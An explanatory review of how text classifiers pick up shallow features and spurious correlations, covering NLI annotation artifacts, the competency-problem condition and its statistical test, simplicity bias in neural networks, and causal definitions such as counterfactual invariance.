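# Shallow features and spurious correlations in text classifiers

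## What shallow features are and why ordinary tests miss them

A text classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text or a pair of texts. For example, it might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or flag toxic online comments. Developers train it on examples labelled by people and usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of new examples on which its label matches the human one. High accuracy can be misleading because the classifier may be relying on shallow features. These are properties a program can detect without understanding the text, such as whether a certain word occurs, how long the text is, what punctuation it has, or how many words two sentences share. In many datasets, some of these features predict the label without determining it. Such a link is usually called a spurious correlation, and a classifier that relies on one can lose much of its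 accuracy on texts where the link is weaker.

### Labels, features and training

The simplest text classifiers give each word a weight. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses as its illustration a classifier that first turns each sentence into a list of counts, one for every word in the vocabulary. These counts are the features. The classifier multiplies each count by the word's weight and adds up the products. A logistic function then turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the label is "positive". Training searches for the weights that minimise a loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the human labels across the training examples. A word gets a large weight if that weight lowers the loss, regardless of why the word tends to appear in positive reviews. Neural networks compute far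 richer features than word counts and can take word order into account, but developers train them by the same kind of error minimisation.

Sentiment analysis of film reviews means deciding from the text alone whether the reviewer liked the film. For *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan asked two computer science graduate students to list words that would indicate a positive or negative review. Counting the students' words ("dazzling", "brilliant", "terrible", "boring" and so on) classified 58% and 64% of the reviews correctly, where guessing would get 50%. A list of fourteen items that the researchers chose after looking at word frequencies reached 69%, though that figure is slightly inflated because they had also looked at the test reviews. Their list included "still" and the question mark, neither of which expresses an opinion. Question marks appear in negative reviews because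 people write things like "What was the director thinking?", and "still" appears in grudging praise. Classifiers trained on the presence of about 16,000 words reached about 83% at best. Pang and colleagues also repeatedly found reviews that any word count ought to get wrong, in which the reviewer opens with "This film should be brilliant", praises the plot and the cast, and then says that the film can't hold up.

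In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". That pair comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how about 2,500 crowd workers contributed to it. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

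A worker who needs a false sentence quickly can negate something in the caption. In one example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the contradicting hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Negation words such as "nobody" and "never" were strong signs of contradiction in the corpus.

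### Three cues, three reasons

When Wang and Culotta fitted their word-weighing classifier to film reviews, it gave heavy positive weights to "spielberg" as well as to words like "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". Many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews, so his name often appears in reviews labelled positive. But the name expresses no judgement, and a critic could swap it for another director's without changing the verdict. Wang and Culotta point out that if Spielberg makes a bad film, the classifier may mark its reviews as positive. Similarly, "seagal", the name of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, had a larger negative weight than "failure".

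"Amazing" is different, since it does mean something favourable. It predicts the positive label because reviewers mostly use it to praise, but it also appears in "an amazing waste of two hours", and negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning. It is the main example in *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which argues that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. The paper accepts that the word helps anyone who only wants to sort real film reviews, but argues that a score earned this way is weak evidence that a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Readers easily confuse this paper with *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), also led by Matt Gardner, which introduced contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to a test example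 that usually change its correct label.

A classifier can't do natural language inference (NLI) properly if it ignores the word "not". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use the example of a premise about a differential that compounds to a hefty sum over time, paired with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The label is contradiction. If "not" is blanked out, no reader can tell what the label should be, whereas a review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant stays positive with his name blanked out. Still, "not" does not produce a contradiction on its own, and the crowd workers' habit of negating the premise makes the word look more decisive in the data than it is. A good classifier has to use "not" together with the rest of the sentence, and a classifier that treats the word as enough to predict contradiction will make mistakes.

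Researchers disagree about which of these cues are spurious. Wang and Culotta count "wonderful" as a genuine cue and would presumably say the same of "amazing", which the 2021 Gardner paper does not accept as genuine. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2026) found in their survey, *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, that very few papers use a causal definition. Other papers call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise to new data, would not be used by a human, or does social harm. "Spielberg" is plainly irrelevant to the task, whereas "not" is plainly relevant. The formal definitions disagree on such cases, but a loose definition is enough to explain how the problem works. A correlation is spurious in this sense if it holds in the data but does not by itself determine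 the label.

### How a held-out test picks the wrong model

Developers normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This detects memorisation, because a classifier that had only stored the training reviews would do badly on the held-out ones. But if a cue runs through the whole collection, a random split puts it in both parts at about the same rate, so the test doesn't reveal whether the classifier relies on it. A test set that shares the quirks of the training data in this way is called in-distribution.

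In an invented collection of film reviews, half are positive. Positive reviews usually end with an exclamation mark and negative ones usually don't, so the presence or absence of the mark matches the label in 90% of cases. One classifier uses only the mark. Another uses the text and gets 88% of reviews right, whether or not the mark matches the label. The table shows how many reviews each classifier gets right out of 1,000 held-out reviews from the same collection and 1,000 from another site, where people use exclamation marks as often in anger as in praise.

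| Test reviews | Number | Cue classifier correct | Reading classifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, mark agrees with label | 900 | 900 | 792 |
| Same collection, mark disagrees | 100 | 0 | 88 |
| Same collection, total | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 880 (88%) |
| Other site, mark agrees with label | 500 | 500 | 440 |
| Other site, mark disagrees | 500 | 0 | 440 |
| Other site, total | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 880 (88%) |

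The cue classifier scores two points higher on the ordinary test, so a developer who relies on that test will choose it. On the other site, its accuracy is no better than chance, while the reading classifier's accuracy stays the same. Such a change between the training data and later data is called a distribution shift, and a model is robust if its accuracy holds when the correlations change but the task does not. The cue classifier would be the better choice only if the developer could be sure that the mark will keep agreeing with the label more than 88% of the time.

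A bigger test set does not help. With 1,000 reviews, a lead of 20 could be luck. With 10,000, the size of SNLI's test set, the expected lead is 200, which is very unlikely to be luck, so the developer is more confident in choosing the wrong model. The evidence against the cue classifier is in the 100 reviews on which it is always wrong, but someone has to suspect the exclamation mark before they can pull those reviews out.

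Training goes astray in much the same way as the choice between finished models. Suppose a training procedure has both signals to work with, the mark and the verdict from reading, each as a plain yes or no, and suppose that their errors are independent. They disagree on 196 of the 1,000 reviews, and the mark is right in 108 of those. The rule with the fewest errors therefore sides with the mark every time, which amounts to throwing the reading away. (With graded evidence the best rule would mix the two, and still lean on the mark wherever the reading was unsure.)

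Real training sets pose the same problem. As Bell and Wang note, infinitely many functions fit any given training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one training finds. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a taxonomy of the field, gives several reasons why models so often learn to rely on the cue. The relevant features may be noisier than the cue, as in the invented example, or the cue may be easier to learn. Very large models can also memorise the few training examples that lack the cue, and so reach a low training error without learning the relevant features well.

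Wang and Culotta saw the same trade-off with real reviews. They divided test sentences into a majority group, in which the spurious words point to the right label, and a minority group, in which they point to the wrong one, such as negative sentences that name Spielberg. Then they removed spurious words from the classifier step by step and measured the area under the ROC curve, which expresses how well a classifier's scores separate the two labels. The area fell by about 20% on the majority group, while on the minority group it rose by up to 20% for film reviews and up to 30% for reviews from Amazon's Kindle store. The combined score went down because the majority group was larger, so a developer watching only that score would have put the words back. Wang and Culotta chose sentences that contained strongly predictive words, so the effect may not be the same size in an average review.

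### Artifact, shortcut and failure

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the general account of the problem, taking most of their examples from image recognition. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would pass a test on similar pictures, since the moons were also smaller. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between location and shape.

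Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In the 2024 taxonomy, a correlation between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task is spurious, and a shortcut exists as soon as a model bases its decisions on such a correlation, whether or not the model has failed yet. The taxonomy's definition is more useful here because it separates claims about the data, the model and the model's later performance, which need different evidence.

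An artifact is a statistically detectable correlation between a feature and a label in a dataset. Counting is enough to establish one, without a model. In SNLI, for instance, half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words or punctuation marks are neutral, compared with the third that an even spread would give. The problem is the mix of examples; as Gururangan and colleagues stress, artifacts do not make any single example wrong. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that already exist in the world from those that data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears on all the pictures of waterbirds and none of the landbirds. More careful sampling would remove the signature's correlation with the label, but a perfectly random sample of film reviews could still link Spielberg with praise.

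A shortcut is a rule that a model has learned from a shallow feature. An artifact in the training data makes a shortcut possible but doesn't prove that the model learned one, because the same data could produce either a classifier that relies on the cue or one that reads the text. The evidence has to come from the model's behaviour. An experimenter can change the cue, leave everything else alone and see whether the output changes. This test works well for a director's name, but Joshi and colleagues explain that it is of little use for "not", because changing that word is likely to change the right answer too.

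A failure is a loss of accuracy on data in which the correlation has changed. A shortcut may never cause a failure if the correlation holds, and poor accuracy on new data does not prove that the model used a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues warn that a test set built to break a correlation usually introduces other new material, such as sentence constructions that were rare in training, which can lower accuracy by itself. Occasionally there is evidence of the correlation, the model's reliance on it, and the resulting failure. Geirhos and colleagues cite work on BERT, a widely used language model, and a dataset of arguments in which the presence of "not" was enough to find the right line of argument more often than chance. BERT relied on such cue words, and its performance dropped to chance on a version of the dataset without the superficial correlations.

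## Theory: the case that no single word should predict the label

*Competency Problems* is based on the claim that readers understand a text by combining many pieces, each of which is a poor guide to the whole on its own. Gardner and colleagues regard this claim as neither new nor controversial. Negation, sarcasm and metaphor can change the effect of any word, including "amazing", so a competent reader would not decide from one word alone. Gardner and colleagues conclude that in a dataset that really tests understanding, no single word should carry information about the label.

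### A dataset in which no word helps

To make this exact, they describe each text as a list of zeros and ones. The entry x_i is 1 if the text has feature i, for instance if it contains "amazing", and 0 otherwise. The label y is also 0 or 1, say negative or positive. A competency problem is then a task in which

p(y = 1 | x_i) = 0.5 for every feature i.

In a competency problem with two labels, half of the texts that contain "amazing" are positive, and so are half of the texts that contain "dreadful", "the" or any other word. With three labels, as in natural language inference, each label applies to a third of the texts that contain a given word. Gardner and colleagues borrowed the name loosely from "competence" in linguistics, referring to people's ability to understand practically any well-formed sentence of their native language.

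*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022), a reply to the paper, gives a dataset of four phrases that meets the condition: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no word on its own predicts the label, but the two words in a phrase together always do. The condition therefore does not make words irrelevant, since the label cannot be determined if either word is ignored.

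The word-weighing classifier from the previous section learns nothing from such data. If the labels are balanced and all its weights start at zero, every text gets a probability of 0.5. Training then raises a word's weight if more than half of the texts with that word are positive and lowers it if fewer than half are. In a competency problem, exactly half are positive for every word, so the weights stay at zero. No other weights would give a lower loss, because the loss of this kind of classifier is convex, which means that it is at its minimum wherever it is flat in every direction. A classifier can only do better by taking account of how words combine.

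The argument has a gap, though, because a word that can occur with either label need not occur equally often with both. A fluent reader who saw only the word "amazing" would guess that the review was positive, and would usually be right. Gardner and colleagues accept this when the goal is only to sort real reviews, and call the word a red herring only when the goal is understanding. In their view, the correlation reflects reviewers' habits in choosing words.

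The missing premise is that a test of understanding should give no points for knowing word frequencies. With balanced labels, an even split for every word guarantees that someone who knows only how often one word goes with each label scores no better than chance. Read this way, the 0.5 is a requirement that a test-maker imposes, and the fact that real reviews don't meet it doesn't refute it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that Gardner and colleagues treat the condition both as an assumption about language and as a standard for datasets. The second reading is much easier to defend. Gardner and colleagues themselves want such data for evaluating systems and, "presumably", for training them.

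The argument is more intuitive for some tasks than for others. In natural language inference, most researchers already find it odd if a word like "cat" or "sleeping" in one of the two sentences predicts the label. The argument is harder to accept for sentiment, because "amazing" does have a favourable meaning. The paper is novel largely because it applies the requirement to such words too.

### How biased collection produces a correlation

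Real datasets don't meet the condition, and Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of why. In their model, a person draws a text from a pool of labelled texts that does meet it. If the text contains word i and has label 0, the person discards it with probability r_i and draws again. Otherwise, the person keeps it. For example, if word i is "amazing" and label 0 is "negative", a high r_i describes someone who rarely thinks "amazing" fits in a negative review.

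To find the share of positive texts among those with word i, let f_i be the share of texts in the pool that contain the word. Half of those texts are positive, so a single draw has probability f_i/2 of being a positive text with the word and the same probability of being a negative one. The person discards the draw with probability f_i r_i/2.

Let A be the probability that the text the person finally keeps contains the word and is positive. Either this happens at the first draw, or the person discards the first draw and starts again with the same probability A of ending up there:

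A = f_i/2 + (f_i r_i/2) A, which gives A = f_i / (2 − f_i r_i).

Let B be the probability that the kept text contains the word, whatever its label. It now also counts the negative texts that survive:

B = f_i/2 + (f_i/2)(1 − r_i) + (f_i r_i/2) B, which gives B = f_i (2 − r_i) / (2 − f_i r_i).

The share of positive texts among the kept texts with the word is A divided by B:

p(y = 1 | x_i) = 1 / (2 − r_i).

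The probability that a text containing the word is positive, 1/(2 − r_i), is 0.5 with no rejection and rises to 1 as r_i approaches 1. It doesn't depend on the word's frequency f_i, so the same rejection rate skews a rare word as much as a common one. For example, if 100 of 1,000 draws contain "amazing", 50 positive and 50 negative, a rejection rate of 0.5 removes 25 of the negative ones. Of the 75 texts left, 50 are positive, or two thirds, which matches 1/(2 − 0.5).

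Collecting more texts in the same way does not remove the correlation. If n of the collected texts contain the word, each of them is independently positive with probability p = 1/(2 − r_i). The positive share among them, p̂, therefore has mean p whatever n is, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n, or (1 − r_i)/(2 − r_i)² divided by n. (Gardner and colleagues mistakenly print this fraction squared, which makes the spread look too small, but their test does not use it.) With a rejection rate of 0.5, the standard deviation of p̂ is about 0.047 after 100 occurrences and 0.005 after 10,000. A larger sample thus tends to bring p̂ closer to two thirds, which makes the correlation easier to detect for the statistician and presumably for the classifier too.

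Gardner and colleagues suggest, without proof, that adding more annotators will tend to cancel out their biases if those biases are unrelated to one another. Shared biases will not cancel, and annotators have plenty of reasons to share them, since they all read the same instructions, live with the same social stereotypes and are used to the same word frequencies.

### A test for one word at a time

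Since an unbiased process gives a share of 0.5, a researcher can test for bias by asking whether the observed share is too far above 0.5 to be luck. Gardner and colleagues use the standard test for a proportion:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here p0 is the share expected without bias, which is 0.5 for two labels. The denominator is the standard deviation of p̂ without bias, so z is the number of standard deviations between the observed share and p0. The test is one-sided because rejection in the model can only raise the share.

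In a large vocabulary, some words will look skewed by chance. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unbiased words could flag about 280 of them. Gardner and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words tested. The chance of a false alarm for any one word is then about 0.00000036, so z has to exceed roughly 4.96.

For two labels, the threshold is therefore p̂ = 0.5 + 4.96/(2√n). A word is suspicious if its positive share reaches about 75% over 100 occurrences, or 52.5% over 10,000. Setting the threshold equal to 1/(2 − r_i) gives the number of occurrences needed to detect a given rejection rate r_i, which is n = (4.96 × (2 − r_i)/r_i)².

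| Rejection rate | Expected positive share | Occurrences needed (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 220 |
| 0.25 | 57.1% | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 8,900 |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 970,000 |

At these counts the expected share equals the threshold, so the test detects the word only about half the time. To detect it 90% of the time, the test needs about 340 occurrences at a rate of 0.5 and about 14,000 at a rate of 0.1. A rare word that the test does not flag may therefore be badly skewed, while a very common word that it flags may be skewed by only a percentage point or two.

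Earlier studies mostly ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of p̂(y | x_i)/p̂(y). If the labels are balanced, this ranking depends only on the share p̂, not on n, the number of times the word occurs. A word that occurs once ranks at the top, so researchers had to exclude rare words with an arbitrary cutoff. The z-test accounts for both the size of the skew and n. In SNLI, where p0 is a third, it flags many more words than such rankings had led researchers to expect.

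The test assumes that occurrences of a word are independent, but they are not. SNLI's crowd workers wrote about 230 pairs each on average, and if one worker uses "nobody" fifty times, those uses are not fifty independent observations. Gardner and colleagues also count a word twice if it appears twice in the same example. Both make z larger than it should be. This hardly matters for words far above the threshold, but it leaves words just above it in doubt. The Bonferroni correction is strict, but it adjusts for testing many words, not for dependence between occurrences.

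### What the model leaves out

Gardner and colleagues model dataset construction as rejection sampling, which draws finished texts from an ideal pool and throws some away. They say this is not a plausible account of annotators' psychology but defend it as a first approximation to the outcome. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes something closer to what crowd workers probably do. They negate the premise to get a false sentence and replace specific words with general ones to get a true one, so that a dog running in a field becomes "An animal is outside". In that paper's data, the word pairs "nobody is" and "nobody has" occur only with contradictions.

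In the model's terms, those pairs have a rejection rate of 1, although the workers rejected nothing and only added a cue to the contradictions. Both processes can produce the same numbers. If writers put "amazing" into twice as many positive reviews as negative ones, two thirds of the reviews with the word are positive, just as when someone discards half of the negative ones. An estimated rejection rate therefore restates the skew on another scale without showing how it arose, which matters to anyone who wants to prevent it. Gardner and colleagues recommend prompting writers with images instead of text, or giving them randomly chosen words to include. Both recommendations are based on how people write, not on the formula. Eisenstein also objects that Gardner and colleagues attribute the correlations too narrowly to bias and priming, since correlations also arise where nobody is biased in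 any ordinary sense.

The formula also assumes that no other word is biased. Suppose that "amazing" occurs in a tenth of all texts, with a rejection rate of 0.5, and that "Tuesday", which has no effect on rejection, occurs independently of it. Some negative texts with "Tuesday" also contain "amazing", and the person discards half of those. The positive share for "Tuesday" then rises to 1/(2 − 0.05), or 51.3%. This effect is so small that "Tuesday" would have to occur about 37,000 times to reach the threshold. But the effects of many words skewed in the same direction would add up, unless the researcher rebalances the labels or sets p0 to the actual share of positive texts.

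A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a feature. Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of "simple features" is somewhat arbitrary, but consider single words uncontroversial. The mathematics works for any property that is either present or absent. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses a language model to propose suspicious patterns, which may be lexical, structural or relational. Each pattern comes with an expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any input, so any of them could serve as an x_i. Eisenstein lists bytes, word pieces, phrases and whole sentences as other candidates, and finds the intuition behind the condition stronger for the smaller units. Schwartz and Stanovsky extend the condition to larger units, because "not" can negate a phrase such as "very good" just as it negates a single word.

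Gardner and colleagues run into the problem themselves when they apply the test to prepositional phrases. The task is to decide whether the phrase attaches to the verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". Their features are pairs of a verb and a preposition, such as "go" and "for". Some pairs almost always go with one answer, and a footnote exempts certain of these from being artifacts. One example is "have" with "of", which all but determines the answer because a phrase beginning with "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions. The exemption is sensible, but nothing in the definition allows for it. Someone has to judge which features are too simple to settle the label before applying the test.

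A condition on the data can also be confused with a condition on the model. Joshi and colleagues take the definition to imply that a learning algorithm should make its predictions uniform given any single feature. This condition applies to the average over all texts that contain a given word, so a good classifier could meet it while being certain about every one of them, as with the four phrases. On ordinary film reviews, however, an accurate classifier would violate it, because most texts containing "amazing" are positive.

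### Why a learner might settle for the simple rule

The argument so far explains how a word comes to predict the label in a dataset. Gardner and colleagues also give a reason why a classifier might fail to learn the more complicated truth, using a measure from the theory of boolean functions. These are rules that turn a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is the number of positions where flipping one bit changes the output:

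s(f, x) = the number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped).

A rule that copies the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 at every input. Parity, which depends on whether the number of ones is even, has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any bit changes the answer. In the four phrases, changing either word reverses the label, so the sensitivity is 2. A competency problem also has an average sensitivity of at least 2 if all inputs are equally likely and the labels are balanced, so a rule that looks at one bit is too simple to solve it.

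Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, applied the idea to language. They estimated how many separate stretches of a text could each change the label if altered alone. A language model proposed plausible replacements, and a strong classifier labelled the results. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", replacing one adjective with another that fits the context leaves the label positive, because the remaining adjectives are still positive. In one inference example, the premise reports that Steve Jobs resigned from Apple, and the hypothesis is that he worked for Apple. Using the models, the researchers identified five separate stretches where a change could break the entailment, such as replacing "Apple" with "Google" in the hypothesis.

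Sentiment tasks scored low on this measure, and tasks that require reasoning scored highest. People who looked for separate label-changing edits also found more of them in inference examples than in film reviews. Real reviews are redundant, which is why classifiers that only count words do well on them and why single words in them correlate so strongly with the label.

A sample of texts seldom shows how sensitive the true rule is. To see that flipping one bit changes the label, a learner needs two examples that differ only in that bit. If 10,000 strings of 40 bits are drawn at random, they form about 50 million pairs, but there are over a trillion possible strings, and the chance that even one pair differs in exactly one bit is about 1 in 550. Without such pairs, some function of low sensitivity may well fit every example. If the learner favors simple functions, and the functions it treats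 as simple tend to have low sensitivity, it will choose that function even when the true one is far more sensitive. Contrast sets are appealing in theory because people can supply the missing pairs by making small edits to examples.

Hahn and colleagues use a language model to generate neighbouring texts that a dataset lacks. Gardner and colleagues warn against doing this when the aim is to find artifacts. The generated texts may give a fair estimate of how sensitive the task is, but they can include the texts that biased collection left out, which makes the dataset look more demanding than it is.

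There is good evidence that neural networks prefer functions of low sensitivity. Hahn and colleagues examined LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one item at a time. Randomly chosen functions of seven bits had a sensitivity of around 4.5 on their measure, and the functions computed by untrained LSTMs had consistently lower sensitivity. LSTMs learned low-sensitivity functions perfectly, but on high-sensitivity ones they were hardly better than chance after 100,000 training steps. That experiment drew examples from all possible inputs, so sparse data can't explain the difference.

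In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer with random starting parameters almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity inputs once the inputs are long enough. They conclude that transformers can't learn parity for arbitrarily long inputs, and in their experiments the bias toward low sensitivity persisted after training. Their theorem also rules out the function that copies the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. But their transformers reliably learned the majority function, which reports whether an input has more ones than zeros and whose output usually doesn't change when one bit is flipped. The bias is therefore closer to one for adding up redundant evidence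 than to one for one-bit rules as such, and adding up evidence is roughly what a classifier does when it weighs favourable words against unfavourable ones.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained transformers on bit strings after flipping some bits at random and leaving the labels unchanged. When the true rule was a random function of a few bits, the transformers typically failed to learn it. They came close to the best possible accuracy on validation data with the same noise but did poorly on clean inputs, especially where the best rule for noisy data was less sensitive than the true one. The preference for less sensitive rules is not absolute, however, since transformers trained on noisy inputs sometimes learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20, and did so more often than LSTMs.

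All these results come from strings of bits and networks trained from scratch, whereas most text classifiers now start from a model pretrained on a large body of text. Hahn and colleagues found that, on more sensitive tasks, classifiers trained without this step tended to improve less over always guessing the most common label. The correlation was −0.71 for a classifier that averages word representations and −0.82 for LSTMs, but only −0.05 for RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. They suggest that pretrained representations already capture the difficult combinations, so a simple rule applied to them is enough. Even so, RoBERTa was less accurate on the more sensitive film reviews than on the others.

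## Theory: causal definitions and the objections to banning every word correlation

A researcher can check Gardner and colleagues' condition by counting labels, but the counts don't distinguish "Spielberg" from "amazing". If 80% of the reviews that contain each word are positive, both words violate the condition to the same degree, even though only "amazing" expresses praise. Other definitions are meant to capture that difference, often in terms of what would happen to the label if the text had contained a different word.

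### Four definitions in use

Wang and Culotta call the link between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. Otherwise the link is spurious. Two human annotators sorted the words by this definition and agreed on 96% of them, disagreeing mainly over slang and abbreviations.

They also tried to approximate the judgement from data by finding pairs of sentences in which different words appear in similar surroundings. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. "Under the direction of spielberg" was matched with "under the direction of kevin", and both sentences were positive, which suggests that "spielberg" does not matter. A single pair is weak evidence, since the rest of the sentence may explain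 the label. A program that combined many such comparisons and learned from 200 to 300 hand-sorted words separated the two kinds of word with an area under the ROC curve of 0.66 to 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5.

Schwartz and Stanovsky find this definition appealing but somewhat subjective, since it could count "not" as a genuine sign of contradiction.

Researchers more often call a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise. Bell and Wang found this reasoning in 126 of the 287 papers they surveyed, and a causal definition in only 12. But researchers rarely specify which new data the correlation should generalise to. No correlation holds in every conceivable collection of texts, so every correlation is spurious unless the definition limits which collections count.

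On the causal definition, a correlation is spurious if changing the feature would not change the label. A correlation can be spurious by this definition and still pass the test of generalisation. Bell and Wang use the example of tides and moonlight, which both vary with the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, yet someone could predict tides from moonlight fairly well.

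The table applies the four definitions to the report's main examples.

| A correlation is spurious if it | "Spielberg" in a film review | "amazing" in a film review | "not" in an inference example |
|---|---|---|---|
| has no genuine reason | Spurious | Genuine | Arguably genuine |
| fails to generalise | Spurious if his next films are bad | Spurious where sarcasm or negation is common | Spurious where writers have other habits |
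| involves any single word | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| is not causal | Spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious, except for the part due to writers' habits |

### Counterfactual invariance

The causal definition needs a precise account of "changing the feature". Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a common way of testing classifiers. A tester changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and expects the predicted sentiment to stay the same. Let Z be the information that should not matter, here the cuisine, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been with Z set to z and all else fixed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

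f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases with a total probability of zero. Eisenstein applies the same idea to the correct label, which is invariant to a feature if changing that feature never changes the label. The obvious rule is that a classifier's output should be invariant to whatever the correct label is invariant to.

Veitch and colleagues leave the choice of Z to the analyst, and say that whether it is reasonable to use a film's genre to predict its rating depends on the application. They do single out one clear case, a purely spurious association, in which Z and the label go together only because of a common cause or the way the data was selected. For instance, book reviewers might be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers might be quicker to mark reviews as helpful. Upbeat reviews would then be marked helpful more often even though they weren't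 more helpful.

In the purely spurious case, and under some further assumptions, the best invariant classifier has the lowest worst-case error across all datasets that share the causal structure and the balance of labels but differ in how strongly Z and the label are associated.

Outside that case, invariance can be too strict. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which makes it more helpful to readers. A classifier invariant to enthusiasm must ignore any length and detail that enthusiasm produced, even if they make reviews more helpful on every website. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant classifier can be worse than the safest one for this reason.

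Nobody can observe how the same review would have read with a different Z, so researchers have to judge invariance indirectly. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical patterns that an invariant classifier must show, and these patterns depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Readers vote on a review's helpfulness after reading it, so the text causes the label. With star ratings, the label causes the text, because the writer already has an opinion and writes the review to explain it.

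Suppose that 80% of romantic comedies and 40% of horror films get positive reviews. A classifier that makes no mistakes will call the same percentages positive, so its output will correlate with genre. Requiring it to call equal shares of both genres positive would force it to make mistakes. When the label causes the text, as with ratings, invariance implies only that the output is unrelated to genre among reviews with the same true rating. For helpfulness votes, invariance implies that the output is unrelated to sentiment overall, provided that a common cause links the votes to sentiment and nobody has filtered the data. A classifier can show the right pattern without being invariant, so testing for these patterns can only rule invariance out.

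### Eisenstein's pizza example

Eisenstein compares the causal definition with the every-word definition in a toy language. Its sentences have a subject, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The verb and the adjective together determine the sentiment. The subject has no effect, so swapping "pizza" for "sushi" doesn't change the label.

A number α between −1 and 1 controls how often each food gets praise:

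| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

Half of all sentences are positive for any α. If the pizza sentences always use the word "pizza", the fraction of them that are positive is (1 + α)/2, which is 80% when α = 0.6.

Two more numbers control negation. A positive sentence uses a plain verb and a favourable adjective ("was delicious") with probability β+, and otherwise a negated verb and an unfavourable adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence uses a plain verb and an unfavourable adjective ("was disappointing") with probability β−, and otherwise a negated verb and a favourable adjective ("wasn't delicious"). Counting the cases gives

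p(positive | "wasn't") = (1 − β+) / (2 − β+ − β−)

p(positive | "delicious") = β+ / (1 + β+ − β−).

The next table gives the positive share for each word at several settings, with one word standing for each category.

| α | β+ | β− | "pizza" | "wasn't" | "delicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
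| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 80% | 20% | 83% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With α = 0.6, "pizza" predicts the label, although changing it never changes the label. In the bottom row, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label on its own, but replacing either with its opposite always reverses the label. Whether a word predicts the label therefore doesn't show whether changing that word would affect the label.

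The bottom row is also the only setting in which no word is informative. "Pizza" is uninformative only if α = 0, "wasn't" only if β+ = β−, and "delicious" only if β+ = 1 − β−. The last two conditions both hold only if β+ = β− = 1/2, which would require people to say "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious", which they don't. Eisenstein points out that a richer grammar would add more conditions of the same kind, so real text will almost never meet them all.

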